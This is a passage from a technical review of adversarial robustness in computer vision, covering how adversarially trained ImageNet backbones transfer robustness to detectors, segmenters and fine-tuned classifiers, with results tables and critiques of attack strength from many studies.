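The relative drop shrinks on both tasks, but on COCO the model with the smaller drop is 3.5 points worse on corrupted images. So the relative drop alone is not enough to decide whether an adversarially trained backbone with a larger ε is better for blurred or noisy input.

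Yamada and Otani found a larger effect from the architecture. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with two ResNet-50s trained to resist corruptions through augmentation (ANT, and DeepAugment combined with AugMix) and with Swin-T, a small Swin Transformer of similar size. These are the relative drops with frozen backbones, where lower is better:

| Backbone | COCO: noise | COCO: blur | COCO: digital | COCO: weather | ADE20K: noise | ADE20K: blur | ADE20K: digital | ADE20K: weather |
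|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 36.1% | 44.0% | 21.2% | 17.6% | 49.0% | 29.4% | 17.0% | 25.7% |
| ANT ResNet-50 | 21.9% | 39.3% | 17.7% | 16.2% | 17.8% | 23.4% | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix ResNet-50 | 16.4% | 29.3% | 15.5% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 19.5% | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Swin-T | 18.0% | 38.2% | 17.9% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 23.5% | 16.4% | 14.3% |

When the backbone is frozen, DeepAugment combined with AugMix has the smallest drop in four of the eight columns and practically ties with ANT in a fifth. Swin-T has the smallest drop in the other three. After full fine-tuning, Swin-T has the smallest average drop on both COCO and ADE20K, although the DeepAugment network is the most robust of the four networks on ImageNet-C. Both augmented ResNets still have smaller drops than the standard one.

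Yamada and Otani suggest that fine-tuning can erase robustness stored in the weights but not robustness that comes from the architecture. This is plausible, but the networks differ in more than architecture. Vision transformers are normally trained with heavy augmentation, and Yamada and Otani fine-tuned Swin with its own published settings. They also acknowledge that two kinds of network are too few for a general claim about architecture.

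Larger Swin models usually had smaller drops, but Swin-B pretrained on ImageNet-1K did worse than the smaller Swin-S. When pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22K, Swin-B did better than Swin-S on ADE20K.

The augmented ResNets lost their advantage on CIFAR-10. After full fine-tuning, the standard ResNet-50 had the smallest drop under corruption of all the networks tested. The experiment did not include the adversarially trained backbones, so it doesn't show whether their robustness transfers to CIFAR-10.

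### Attacks on detectors

Without adversarial training, detectors are easy to attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) built COCO detectors on eight frozen backbones, seven trained without labels and one with labels. Averaged over seven attacks, the detectors' AP fell by between 50% and 67%, and the detector whose backbone was trained with labels had the largest drop.

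*On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) provides the most direct evidence that starting from a robust backbone helps. Its detectors are also trained on adversarial examples of the detection task, so the results apply to adversarial rather than ordinary fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues began by testing earlier defences with a stronger attack. Earlier tests had used PGD with steps as large as the whole perturbation budget, whereas they used 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget. They ran three attacks on the detector's loss, one through the categories, one through the box positions, and one through both with a correction for rare categories. One defence, AARD, had a reported AP50 of 41.5% under the category attack on VOC. With the smaller steps and the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, its AP50 was 0.7%. They did not run AutoAttack, which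 is slow on detectors and partly specific to classification, so their own scores may also be somewhat too high.

The training recipe starts from a robust ImageNet backbone and fine-tunes the whole detector with the "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues, using four repeats per batch. The optimiser is AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, and the backbone's learning rate is a tenth of the rate for the rest of the detector. The recipe takes about as much compute as standard training.

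On VOC, this recipe raised the AP50 of Faster R-CNN under the category attack from 19.0% to 32.2%, compared with adversarial training from a standard start. It also raised AP50 on clean images from 58.5% to 69.7%. (A detector with no adversarial training had 80.4% on clean images and 0.1% under attack.) These gains combine the effects of the new start, the optimiser and the learning rate. An ablation separates them:

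| Starting backbone | Optimiser | Backbone learning rate | Clean AP50 | AP50 under category attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ImageNet | SGD | Full | 44.6% | 15.7% |
| Standard, ImageNet | AdamW | Full | 48.4% | 18.3% |
| Standard, then ordinary detection training on VOC | SGD | Full | 58.5% | 19.0% |
| Standard, then ordinary detection training on VOC | AdamW | Full | 54.2% | 20.0% |
| Robust, ImageNet | SGD | Full | 64.7% | 29.0% |
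| Robust, ImageNet | AdamW | Full | 54.2% | 21.2% |
| Robust, ImageNet | SGD | One tenth | 67.9% | 31.1% |
| Robust, ImageNet | AdamW | One tenth | 69.7% | 32.2% |
| Robust, ImageNet | AdamW | Zero (frozen) | 64.5% | 30.0% |

Replacing the standard ImageNet backbone with a robust one raises AP50 under attack by 13.3 points when the detector is trained with SGD at the full learning rate, but by only 2.9 points with AdamW. The most likely reason is that AdamW at the full rate changes the weights so much that most of the effect of adversarial pretraining is lost. Freezing the backbone preserves almost all the benefit, which suggests that the released weights supply most of the detector's robustness and the new parts mainly have to be trained to use it.

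The ablation does not include a run that starts from a standard backbone and uses the reduced learning rate. Some of the gap between the best robust run and the standard runs could therefore come from the learning rate, although a standard backbone has little robustness to preserve. When Li and colleagues extended adversarial training from a standard backbone, robustness improved a little and then levelled off well below their recipe's result.

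On COCO, they tested Faster R-CNN and two detectors with quite different designs. FCOS predicts boxes in a single stage, and DN-DETR uses a transformer to predict the whole set of objects at once. Each cell gives AP50 on clean images first and under the category attack, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, second:

| Training and starting backbone | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DN-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, standard ResNet-50 | 62.2 / 0.1 | 60.9 / 1.4 | 61.9 / 0.2 |
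| Adversarial training, standard ResNet-50 | 41.2 / 18.6 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 44.8 / 18.4 |
| Adversarial training, robust ResNet-50 | 49.3 / 25.5 | 46.6 / 25.2 | 49.1 / 27.7 |
| Adversarial training, robust ConvNeXt-T | 55.4 / 32.4 | 53.8 / 31.7 | 52.0 / 32.0 |

The robust ResNet-50 improves all three detectors on both measures, but the gain depends on the attack. When the attack targets box positions, DN-DETR scores 43.6% with the standard backbone and 43.8% with the robust one. Even with the best backbone in the table, a robust detector's clean AP50 is about 7 to 10 points lower than with ordinary training, and it drops a further 20 or more under attack. Results are worst on small objects, where all three detectors have an AP of only 5–7% under the category attack, even with the robust ResNet-50.

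Li and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more for robustness than the rest of the detector. With a robust ResNet-50, the three detector designs differ by at most 2.5 points under attack, whereas changing the backbone to ConvNeXt-T adds 4.3 to 6.9 points. Adversarial examples made for one detector also worked better against another with the same backbone than against one with a different one.

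Better adversarial pretraining helps even when the architecture stays the same. Li and colleagues compared two robust ConvNeXt-Ts, one from Debenedetti and colleagues with 44.4% robust accuracy on ImageNet and one from Liu and colleagues with 48.8%. Detectors built on the second scored 2.2 to 3.1 points higher in AP50 under attack, and they also scored higher on clean images. ImageNet robust accuracy seems a reasonable guide for choosing a checkpoint for detection, although two checkpoints are a small sample.

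One possible reason the backbone matters is that a small disturbance grows as it passes through the layers, so it is best to suppress it early. Li and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50 classifier on 100 ImageNet categories. Adversarially training only the first half of the network gave 38.6% accuracy under PGD at 4/255, compared with 9.9% when they trained only the second half. The experiment supports the explanation but involves no detector, and the halves of a classifier do not correspond to a detector's backbone and head.

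*PBCAT* (2025), a method for training detectors to resist physical attacks such as printed patches, also starts from a robust ResNet-50 from Salman and colleagues. It describes robust backbones as a requirement for successful adversarial training of detectors. That is somewhat too strong, since the detectors in the table above that started from standard backbones gained some robustness, though they remained well behind those that started from robust ones. Training on COCO took 38 to 48 hours with PBCAT, depending on the detector, compared with 26 to 34 hours with the recipe of Li and colleagues. Neither range includes adversarial training on ImageNet, which the released weights make unnecessary.

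### Attacks on segmentation

Robustness is harder to measure for segmentation because an attack has to change the predictions for 100,000 or more pixels at once. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, explain why the usual cross-entropy loss works badly for this. Its gradient with respect to the correct category's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that category. A pixel that the model still gets right with p = 0.6 has a gradient of size 0.4, while a pixel that is already wrong with p = 0.01 has one of size 0.99. Much of the attack's effort therefore goes to pixels that the model already gets wrong.

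Their Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) uses three other losses. Two are forms of cross-entropy that exclude pixels the model already gets wrong, and one of these gives extra weight to rare categories to lower mIoU. The third is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, whose gradient vanishes as p approaches zero. In the example above, its gradient for the pixel already wrong is about a fifth of its gradient for the pixel still right.

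SEA runs 300 steps with each loss, starting at twice the permitted budget and reducing it to 1.5 times and then to the permitted size. It then combines the most damaging results. Measured robustness depends heavily on the attack. On one robust VOC model at 8/255, an earlier attack called CosPGD reduced mIoU to 47.3%, while SEA reduced it to 34.6%. DDC-AT, an earlier defence that had seemed robust, had an mIoU of 0.1% under SEA at only 2/255.

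Croce and colleagues then trained segmenters against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, starting from either standard or robust ImageNet backbones. The robust backbones came mostly from Singh and colleagues. These are the mIoU scores for UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone, all measured with SEA:

| Data set | Start | Attack steps in training | Epochs | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Standard | 2 | 50 | 77.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
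| VOC | Robust | 2 | 50 | 75.9% | 60.8% | 21.0% |
| VOC | Standard | 2 | 300 | 76.3% | 59.6% | 16.6% |
| VOC | Standard | 5 | 50 | 73.1% | 59.0% | 28.2% |
| VOC | Robust | 5 | 50 | 75.2% | 64.9% | 34.6% |
| VOC | Standard | 5 | 300 | 75.5% | 64.8% | 35.1% |
| ADE20K | Standard | 5 | 128 | 26.1% | 12.8% | 3.3% |
| ADE20K | Robust | 5 | 32 | 25.2% | 13.7% | 5.0% |
| ADE20K | Robust | 5 | 128 | 31.7% | 17.2% | 4.9% |

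With two attack steps and 50 epochs, the VOC model becomes robust only if it starts from a robust backbone. With five steps, the robust backbone raises robust mIoU by about six points at both budgets and also improves clean mIoU. But after 300 epochs, the model with a standard backbone catches up almost exactly, so on VOC the robust backbone mainly reduces training time, by a factor of six. In detection, longer training from a standard backbone did not catch up.

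On ADE20K, training for 32 epochs from a robust backbone gives slightly more robustness than 128 epochs from a standard one, but slightly lower clean mIoU. With equal training, the robust backbone is ahead by 5.6 points on clean images and 4.4 points under attack at 4/255. Croce and colleagues did not train the standard backbone for longer on ADE20K, so it might catch up there too.

Robust backbones also help other networks. On VOC, starting from a robust backbone raised the mIoU of UPerNet with ConvNeXt-S at 4/255 from 61.6% to 66.0%. On ADE20K, it raised the mIoU of Segmenter, a transformer-based model with a ViT-S backbone, from 11.1% to 14.9%. The older ResNet-50 from Salman and colleagues is a weaker choice. In a PSPNet trained on VOC, it reached 47.7% at 4/255 and 11.2% at 8/255, far below the ConvNeXt models, although those models also use a different decoder.

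These segmenters have limited robustness. On VOC, the ConvNeXt-T model initialized from a robust backbone still labels 88.6% of pixels correctly under attack at 4/255. On ADE20K it labels only 55.5% correctly, and its mIoU of 17.2% means that it misses many of the rarer categories. The true scores could be lower, because SEA doesn't include a gradient-free attack. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a later collection of benchmarks for segmentation and detection, includes the VOC model among its examples of robust training and concludes that segmentation methods are still far from reliable under attack.

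## Does adversarial robustness survive ordinary fine-tuning?

Some adversarial robustness can survive ordinary fine-tuning. If the robust backbone is frozen and only a new output layer is trained on ordinary images, the model keeps some robustness, and keeps most of it when the new images resemble ImageNet's. If fine-tuning updates all the weights, the results range from almost total loss of robustness to robust accuracies above 85%. The high accuracies come from attacks with budgets of 1/255 or less, and none of the tests below covers a fully fine-tuned ImageNet backbone at the usual budget of 4/255.

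### Why a frozen backbone can pass on robustness

With a frozen backbone g and a linear output layer, the score of category j is Wⱼ · g(x), where Wⱼ holds one weight per feature. An attack on the image can change the scores only by moving the features. If the model assigns x to category y, the lead of y over a rival j is (W_y − Wⱼ) · g(x), and a change δ alters that lead by at most

‖W_y − Wⱼ‖ · ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖

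because the dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths. The prediction therefore stays the same if, for every rival j,

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ < (lead of y over j) / ‖W_y − Wⱼ‖

In a two-category task with a lead of 6 and a weight difference of length 1.5, the prediction is safe as long as the features move by less than 6/1.5 = 4. If a robust backbone's features move by at most 3, the lead is still at least 1.5 under attack. If a standard backbone's features can move by 20, the lead could fall by as much as 30. The features might move in a harmless direction, making the drop smaller, but this isn't guaranteed.

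Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove this condition and a related bound on the loss. For the cross-entropy loss and a given set of images, it is

average loss under attack − average clean loss ≤ 2 · (length of the longest Wⱼ) · average of [ maximum over δ in Δ of ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ]

The last factor, the average feature movement, doesn't depend on labels or the output layer, so a user can estimate it from a sample of unlabelled images before training anything.

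They tested both results on the robust ×2 WideResNet-50 of Salman and colleagues, using PGD with 20 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. On ImageNet itself, the average feature movement was 1.27. These are the results with frozen features:

| New task | Average feature movement | Accuracy under PGD | Images that meet the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scene) | 2.75 | 85.3% | 56.2% |
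| CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 15.8% | 0.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 0% | 0% |

Robustness transfers well to the scene photographs but hardly at all to the enlarged low-resolution images. Yet Salman and colleagues found that frozen robust backbones greatly improved clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, a low-resolution dataset, so a gain in clean accuracy doesn't show that the new model is robust.

Every image that met the condition withstood PGD, but so did many that didn't meet it. The bound on the loss is looser still. On Intel Image, the longest weight vector had a length of 1.4, so the bound allows the loss to rise by 2 × 1.4 × 2.75 = 7.7, while the actual rise was 0.14. Meeting the condition also doesn't prove robustness in practice, because PGD may miss the change to the image that moves the features most.

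Nern and colleagues also recommend penalising large weights in the output layer, because smaller weights give a smaller bound. On CIFAR-10, such a penalty reduced the gap between the loss under attack and the clean loss from 4.14 to 3.57. But a smaller gap need not mean more robust predictions. For example, halving every weight in the output layer halves both the leads and the weight differences, so the same images still meet the condition.

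Two 2025 papers support the general link between a backbone's robustness and that of the downstream model. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation Model?* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) connects steadier features with more robust downstream models in theory and experiments. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* reports that backbones more vulnerable than others on ImageNet mostly remain so after a linear layer is trained on them for a new task.

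### What frozen features keep

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, had already measured how much robustness frozen features pass on. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the "free" method at an ℓ∞ budget of 5/255, which gave it 59.05% clean accuracy and about 27% under PGD with 20 steps. They then froze it and trained a new output layer on ordinary CIFAR images. They did the same with wide ResNets trained on CIFAR itself at 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy first and accuracy under the 20-step attack second:

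| Backbone's training data | New task | Budget | Standard backbone (%) | Robust backbone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 90.49 / 0.01 | 88.33 / 22.66 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 72.84 / 0.05 | 68.88 / 15.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 83.05 / 0.00 | 72.05 / 17.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 49.66 / 0.00 | 41.59 / 11.63 |
| Half of CIFAR-100's categories | The other half | 8/255 | 71.44 / 0.00 | 58.48 / 15.86 |
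| Half of CIFAR-100's categories | The same half | 8/255 | 80.20 / 0.00 | 64.96 / 25.16 |

The standard backbones transfer no robustness. The robust ImageNet backbone transfers a useful amount, but a ResNet-50 trained adversarially on the enlarged CIFAR images from the start reached 53.11% on CIFAR-10 and 29.54% on CIFAR-100 under the same attack, about twice the accuracy achieved with the robust ImageNet backbone. Based on the last two rows, new categories alone appear to lower robust accuracy by about nine points, even when the images come from the same collection.

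In this table, the robust backbone always has lower clean accuracy than the standard one, whereas Salman and colleagues found it much more accurate on CIFAR-10 with fixed features. Most of the disagreement comes from the standard ResNet-50, which reached 90.5% here but less than 80% in their experiments.

The robust accuracies are also hard to reconcile. Shafahi and colleagues' frozen ImageNet backbone kept 22.7% on CIFAR-10 at 5/255, but Nern and colleagues' kept only 15.8% at 1/255, a much weaker attack. The networks differ, and the attacks may have been applied to images of different sizes. Nern and colleagues enlarged the images to 256 × 256 before attacking them, so the attack could alter 196,608 values. If Shafahi and colleagues attacked the original 32 × 32 images, their attack could alter only 3,072.

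### Retraining more of the network

Shafahi and colleagues divided a robust CIFAR network into 17 blocks to find out where its robustness is stored. They reset the last block to random weights and retrained it on ordinary images from the same data set, then repeated this with the last two blocks, the last three, and so on. Retraining only the final layers left robust accuracy intact or slightly higher, but it dropped suddenly as they retrained more blocks. Most of the robustness therefore depends on the earlier layers. The experiment is harsher than normal fine-tuning, which starts from the released weights instead of random ones.

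Nern and colleagues compared frozen features with full-network transfer, and also with a two-stage method that trains the output layer first and then everything. The two-stage method aims to avoid large early updates to the backbone while the output layer is still random. Cells again give clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD:

| Backbone and budget | New task | Frozen (%) | Full network (%) | Two-stage (%) |
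|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1/255 | CIFAR-10 | 92.4 / 15.8 | 98.6 / 38.4 | 98.5 / 44.5 |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 87.2 / 0.0 | 95.7 / 63.5 | 95.6 / 73.9 |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Intel Image | 91.2 / 85.3 | 93.9 / 85.8 | 93.9 / 85.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9 / 42.2 | 94.2 / 3.9 | 93.9 / 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 84.0 / 56.2 | 95.1 / 40.0 | 95.0 / 36.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Intel Image | 78.5 / 56.8 | 90.1 / 7.5 | 89.2 / 27.1 |

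Retraining the ImageNet backbone improves both clean accuracy and robustness, while retraining the CIFAR-100 backbone raises clean accuracy but removes most of the robustness. Feature movement follows the same pattern. Full-network transfer reduced the ImageNet backbone's average movement from 53.2 to 9.0 on Fashion-MNIST, but raised the CIFAR-100 backbone's from 0.98 to 8.93 on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training therefore seems to make features more stable if they reacted badly to the new images, and less stable if they were already stable.

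This doesn't establish that ImageNet backbones withstand retraining better, because the attack on the CIFAR-100 backbones had eight times the budget. The full-network transfer runs also lasted only ten epochs and used a low learning rate for the ImageNet backbone. In the detection experiments, a higher backbone learning rate removed much of the benefit of starting from a robust backbone, and the same could happen in classification.

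### Holding the features near the originals

Shafahi and colleagues proposed a way to retrain the whole backbone without losing its robustness. It adds a penalty for moving away from the original robust features g₀(x):

minimise over g and h: average of [ L(h(g(x)), y) + λ · ‖g(x) − g₀(x)‖ ]

The method adapts Learning without Forgetting, a technique for teaching a network a new task without losing an old one. For the first half of training, only the output layer changes. The original features of every training image are computed once and reused, so the method adds little work, but it rules out data augmentation, which would change those features. The results for a CIFAR-100 backbone retrained on CIFAR-10, under 20-step PGD at 8/255, were:

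| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| λ = 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
| λ = 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% |
| λ = 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| λ = 0.01 | 77.73% | 17.55% |
| λ = 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |
| Frozen robust backbone | 72.05% | 17.70% |
| Frozen standard backbone | 83.05% | 0.00% |

The setting in the first row is close to ordinary fine-tuning, and the resulting model has almost no robustness left. With λ = 0.005, the model is as robust as the frozen backbone and 7.3 points more accurate on clean images, though 3.7 points less accurate on them than the frozen standard backbone.

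The penalty has a theoretical gap. By the triangle inequality, the movement of the new features under attack is at most

‖g(x + δ) − g₀(x + δ)‖ + ‖g₀(x + δ) − g₀(x)‖ + ‖g₀(x) − g(x)‖

The original backbone is robust, so its features change little under attack, and the penalty keeps the fine-tuned backbone's features close to the original's on clean training images. Nothing in training limits how much the two backbones differ on attacked images. The method evidently works in this experiment anyway, but Shafahi and colleagues tried it only between CIFAR tasks, not with an ImageNet backbone. *BIRD* (2025) argues that such methods need features that suit the new domain, and that this requires large and varied pretraining data.

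### What standard backbones pass on

A standard backbone can leave the new model easier to attack than if it had started from random weights. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, compared ResNet-18s on seven data sets, including Alphabet, a set of noisy letters they made themselves. The attack was PGD with ten steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which must be on the 0–255 scale. Cells give clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, and all the pretrained networks had full-network transfer:

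| Data set | Random start (%) | Standard backbone (%) | Robust backbone (%) | Robust backbone + penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.6 / 40.2 | 89.8 / 15.7 | 86.0 / 75.4 | 86.5 / 77.7 |
| NICO (includes animals) | 81.3 / 53.5 | 94.3 / 28.3 | 92.3 / 83.9 | 91.7 / 85.5 |
| Flowers | 61.3 / 56.0 | 92.0 / 27.9 | 86.2 / 78.0 | 87.2 / 81.4 |
| Cars | 74.5 / 53.6 | 81.3 / 18.6 | 61.9 / 45.5 | 64.8 / 53.5 |
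| Food | 74.5 / 28.2 | 78.9 / 22.3 | 70.5 / 44.5 | 70.0 / 47.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4 / 57.3 | 95.5 / 1.3 | 95.8 / 66.1 | 95.6 / 88.6 |
| Alphabet | 100.0 / 99.9 | 99.9 / 2.9 | 99.9 / 99.3 | 100.0 / 99.9 |

On average, the standard backbone raises clean accuracy from 78.2% to 90.2% but lowers accuracy under attack from 55.5% to 16.7%. The robust backbone reaches 84.7% clean accuracy and 70.4% accuracy under attack. Freezing the standard backbone lowers accuracy under attack further, to between 0% and 10.3%.

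Zhang and colleagues trace the weakness to non-robust features that come with the ImageNet weights. They computed a single perturbation that fools the ImageNet model on most images, then added it to images from the new tasks. It greatly reduced the accuracy of models that started from ImageNet weights but barely affected those that started from random weights. The weakness was generally greater on data sets less like ImageNet. Models fine-tuned from larger backbones were less vulnerable. Averaged over the seven data sets, accuracy under attack rose from 16.7% with a ResNet-18 to 29.6% with a ×2 WideResNet-101.

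Their proposed remedy, in the last column, starts from a robust backbone and penalises the steepness of its features during fine-tuning:

average of [ maximum over x′ within ε of x of ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞ ]

This is the largest change in the features relative to the size of the change in the image, which is much the same quantity as in the bound for frozen features. The method improves on a robust start alone by 22.5 points on CIFAR-10, 8.0 on Cars, and at most 3.4 elsewhere. Finding x′ requires an attack during training, so the method takes more compute than ordinary fine-tuning.

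The attack used in this table is too weak to measure robust accuracy. With AutoAttack at the same budget, the randomly initialised model's accuracy fell from 40.2% to 5.6% on Pets and from 56.0% to 3.5% on Flowers. Single-step FGSM also reduced the randomly initialised models' accuracy more than ten-step PGD did on five of the seven data sets, which suggests that the PGD settings were poor. Under AutoAttack, the models fine-tuned from the standard backbone were still less robust than the randomly initialised ones on six data sets, but they were more robust on Flowers (11.4% against 3.5%). Zhang and colleagues report no AutoAttack results for the robust backbones, so we can't tell how much of those backbones' advantage would remain.

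### Testing the fine-tuned model

PGD can overestimate robustness after ordinary fine-tuning, even with reasonable settings. Shafahi and colleagues added hidden layers to a frozen standard ImageNet backbone and trained them on CIFAR-100. With five added layers, accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 6.61%, although the backbone's features were no more robust than before. The layers fitted the training images perfectly, and very confident predictions leave the cross-entropy loss with almost no gradient for PGD to follow. A different attack, whose loss does not flatten out, brought accuracy back to 0%, but it did not break models built on the robust backbone. PGD and AutoAttack results differ by only a few points right after adversarial training, but that difference therefore does not predict the gap after ordinary fine-tuning, which no longer rewards resistance to attack.

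Recent work has mostly studied standard backbones. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a standard ViT-B with seven methods and attacked it repeatedly during training, using 15-step PGD at 1/255. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose to about 25% after about 400 updates and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy climbed to about 90%. Stopping early might therefore preserve some robustness but result in lower clean accuracy. They leave adversarially trained backbones to future work.

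John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, tested FGSM, PGD and random noise on three standard networks fine-tuned on small-image data sets. They report only the lowest and highest accuracy over budgets from 0.001 to 0.5. For DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, the lowest accuracy was 17.6% under PGD and 17.2% under random noise. An attack that lowers accuracy no more than random noise does is probably not working. If the budgets are on the usual 0–1 scale, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same grey square, so true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at that budget cannot exceed 10%. The study is therefore weak evidence about adversarial robustness, and it includes no robust backbones.

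A limited search in October 2026 found no 2025 or 2026 study that ran AutoAttack on a robust ImageNet backbone after ordinary fine-tuning. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) uses AutoAttack, but on models fine-tuned with adversarial examples.

Public weights also give an attacker a substitute model to study. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found in *Defense That Attacks* that perturbations made on robust models transfer to other models more readily than those made on standard ones.

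## If the new task needs robustness, is a robust backbone the better start?

A robust backbone is usually the better start. When the new task has only a few thousand training images, adversarial fine-tuning gives higher robust accuracy from a robust backbone than from a standard one in most direct comparisons. The advantage is largest when training is short or the backbone stays frozen. The main exceptions are standard backbones pretrained on far more images than ImageNet-1K contains, and these need a training procedure that lets them learn the new task before the attacks reach full strength.

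### Why small data sets make it hard

Adversarial fine-tuning trains the model on adversarial examples of the new task. Some versions update all the weights, and others update only the output layer or a few added parts. The attack often uses seven steps, which makes an epoch take about eight times as much compute as in ordinary fine-tuning.

On a small data set, the shortage of images is a bigger problem than the compute. Adversarial training already has a large generalisation gap, as Debenedetti and colleagues note, and the model also trains on few attacked images. Fifty epochs on Flowers provide about 102,000, less than a tenth of a single ImageNet epoch, while fifty epochs on ImageNet provide about 64 million. This may be why starting from a standard backbone works well for adversarial training on ImageNet itself but can fail on a small task.

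### Robust and standard starts with the same training

In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023), Hua, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned robust and standard versions of ViT-B and Swin-B on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256. They used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 throughout training and tried six fine-tuning methods. One method updates all the weights, and another updates only the output layer. The other four keep most of the backbone fixed and train either selected weights or small additions. LoRA, for example, adds small trainable matrices.

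Starting from a robust backbone gave higher robust accuracy than starting from a standard one with every method, network and data set. With a standard backbone, updating all the weights worked best. None of the other methods reached 20% robust accuracy on Caltech-256 under ten-step PGD, and training only the output layer gave less than 5% on both data sets. Starting from CLIP, which was trained on far more images, was no better than starting from a standard ImageNet model.

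### A robust start for the output layer

Adversarial fine-tuning normally starts with a random output layer. Robust linear initialisation (RoLI), which Hua and colleagues propose, trains that layer first, as in the two-stage method that Nern and colleagues tested with ordinary images:

1. Freeze the robust backbone and train only the output layer, on adversarial examples.
2. Keep that output layer and adversarially fine-tune the whole network.

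These are their results for a robust Swin-B. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack. The budget in the tests was 8/255 for the CIFAR data sets and 4/255 for the others, which include CUB (200 bird species) and Stanford Dogs (120 breeds).

| Method | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Caltech-256 (%) | CUB (%) | Dogs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, random output layer | 93.0 / 54.9 | 74.4 / 31.8 | 77.4 / 62.6 | 70.8 / 49.7 | 65.9 / 42.5 |
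| Output layer only | 84.2 / 26.6 | 67.7 / 18.4 | 81.8 / 65.7 | 69.9 / 40.4 | 91.6 / 73.5 |
| All weights, RoLI | 94.2 / 56.3 | 76.3 / 32.7 | 83.8 / 70.4 | 74.3 / 52.1 | 91.6 / 73.5 |

RoLI raises average robust accuracy from 48.3% to 57.0%, but Dogs accounts for about 70% of that gain. On the other four data sets, the gain is between 0.9 and 7.8 points. On Dogs, RoLI scores the same as training the output layer alone, so the second stage changed almost nothing. The breeds and photographs in Stanford Dogs come from ImageNet, so the backbone had already learned to recognise them. The result is therefore weak evidence about new tasks.

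Hua and colleagues also compare RoLI with two earlier methods, but those used a ResNet-50. A Swin-B with a randomly initialized output layer already beats both on average, so part of RoLI's lead comes from the network.

A version that takes less compute first trains the output layer on ordinary images. On Caltech-256, under PGD at 8/255, this raised robust accuracy from 49.1% to 52.9%, compared with 55.4% for RoLI, and gave nearly the same clean accuracy as RoLI. Using a weaker attack in the first stage also saves compute. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* reports no significant difference between single-step FGSM and PGD in that stage, although PGD gives slightly more robustness in the second.

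One can predict from ordinary training whether the output layer alone will be enough. For 51 models on five data sets, Hua and colleagues calculated

(score with output layer only − score with all weights) / score with all weights

once for clean accuracy after ordinary training and once for robust accuracy after adversarial training. The two numbers had a correlation of 0.90. If frozen features match full fine-tuning on ordinary images, adversarially training only the output layer will probably give about as much robustness as adversarially training everything.

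This works only up to the backbone's budget, which was 4/255 here. Among the six methods with a random start, training only the output layer gave the best result on Dogs at 4/255. At 8/255, output-layer training reached 30.9%, while a method that adds small trainable modules to each layer reached 36.3%.

### Keeping the pretrained statistics

*TWINS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) preserves a different part of the robust backbone. ResNets use batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean from each feature and divides by a standard deviation. In training, these statistics come from the current batch, and the network stores running averages for later use. Ordinary fine-tuning gradually replaces the stored ImageNet statistics with those of the new task.

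TWINS trains two networks with shared weights. The frozen one always normalises with the ImageNet statistics, and the adaptive one uses the current batch. Each batch of adversarial examples is split in half, and training minimises

loss of the adaptive network on one half + λ · loss of the frozen network on the other half

The attack targets the adaptive network, which is also the one kept after training. Because the batch is split, training takes hardly any more time or memory than usual.

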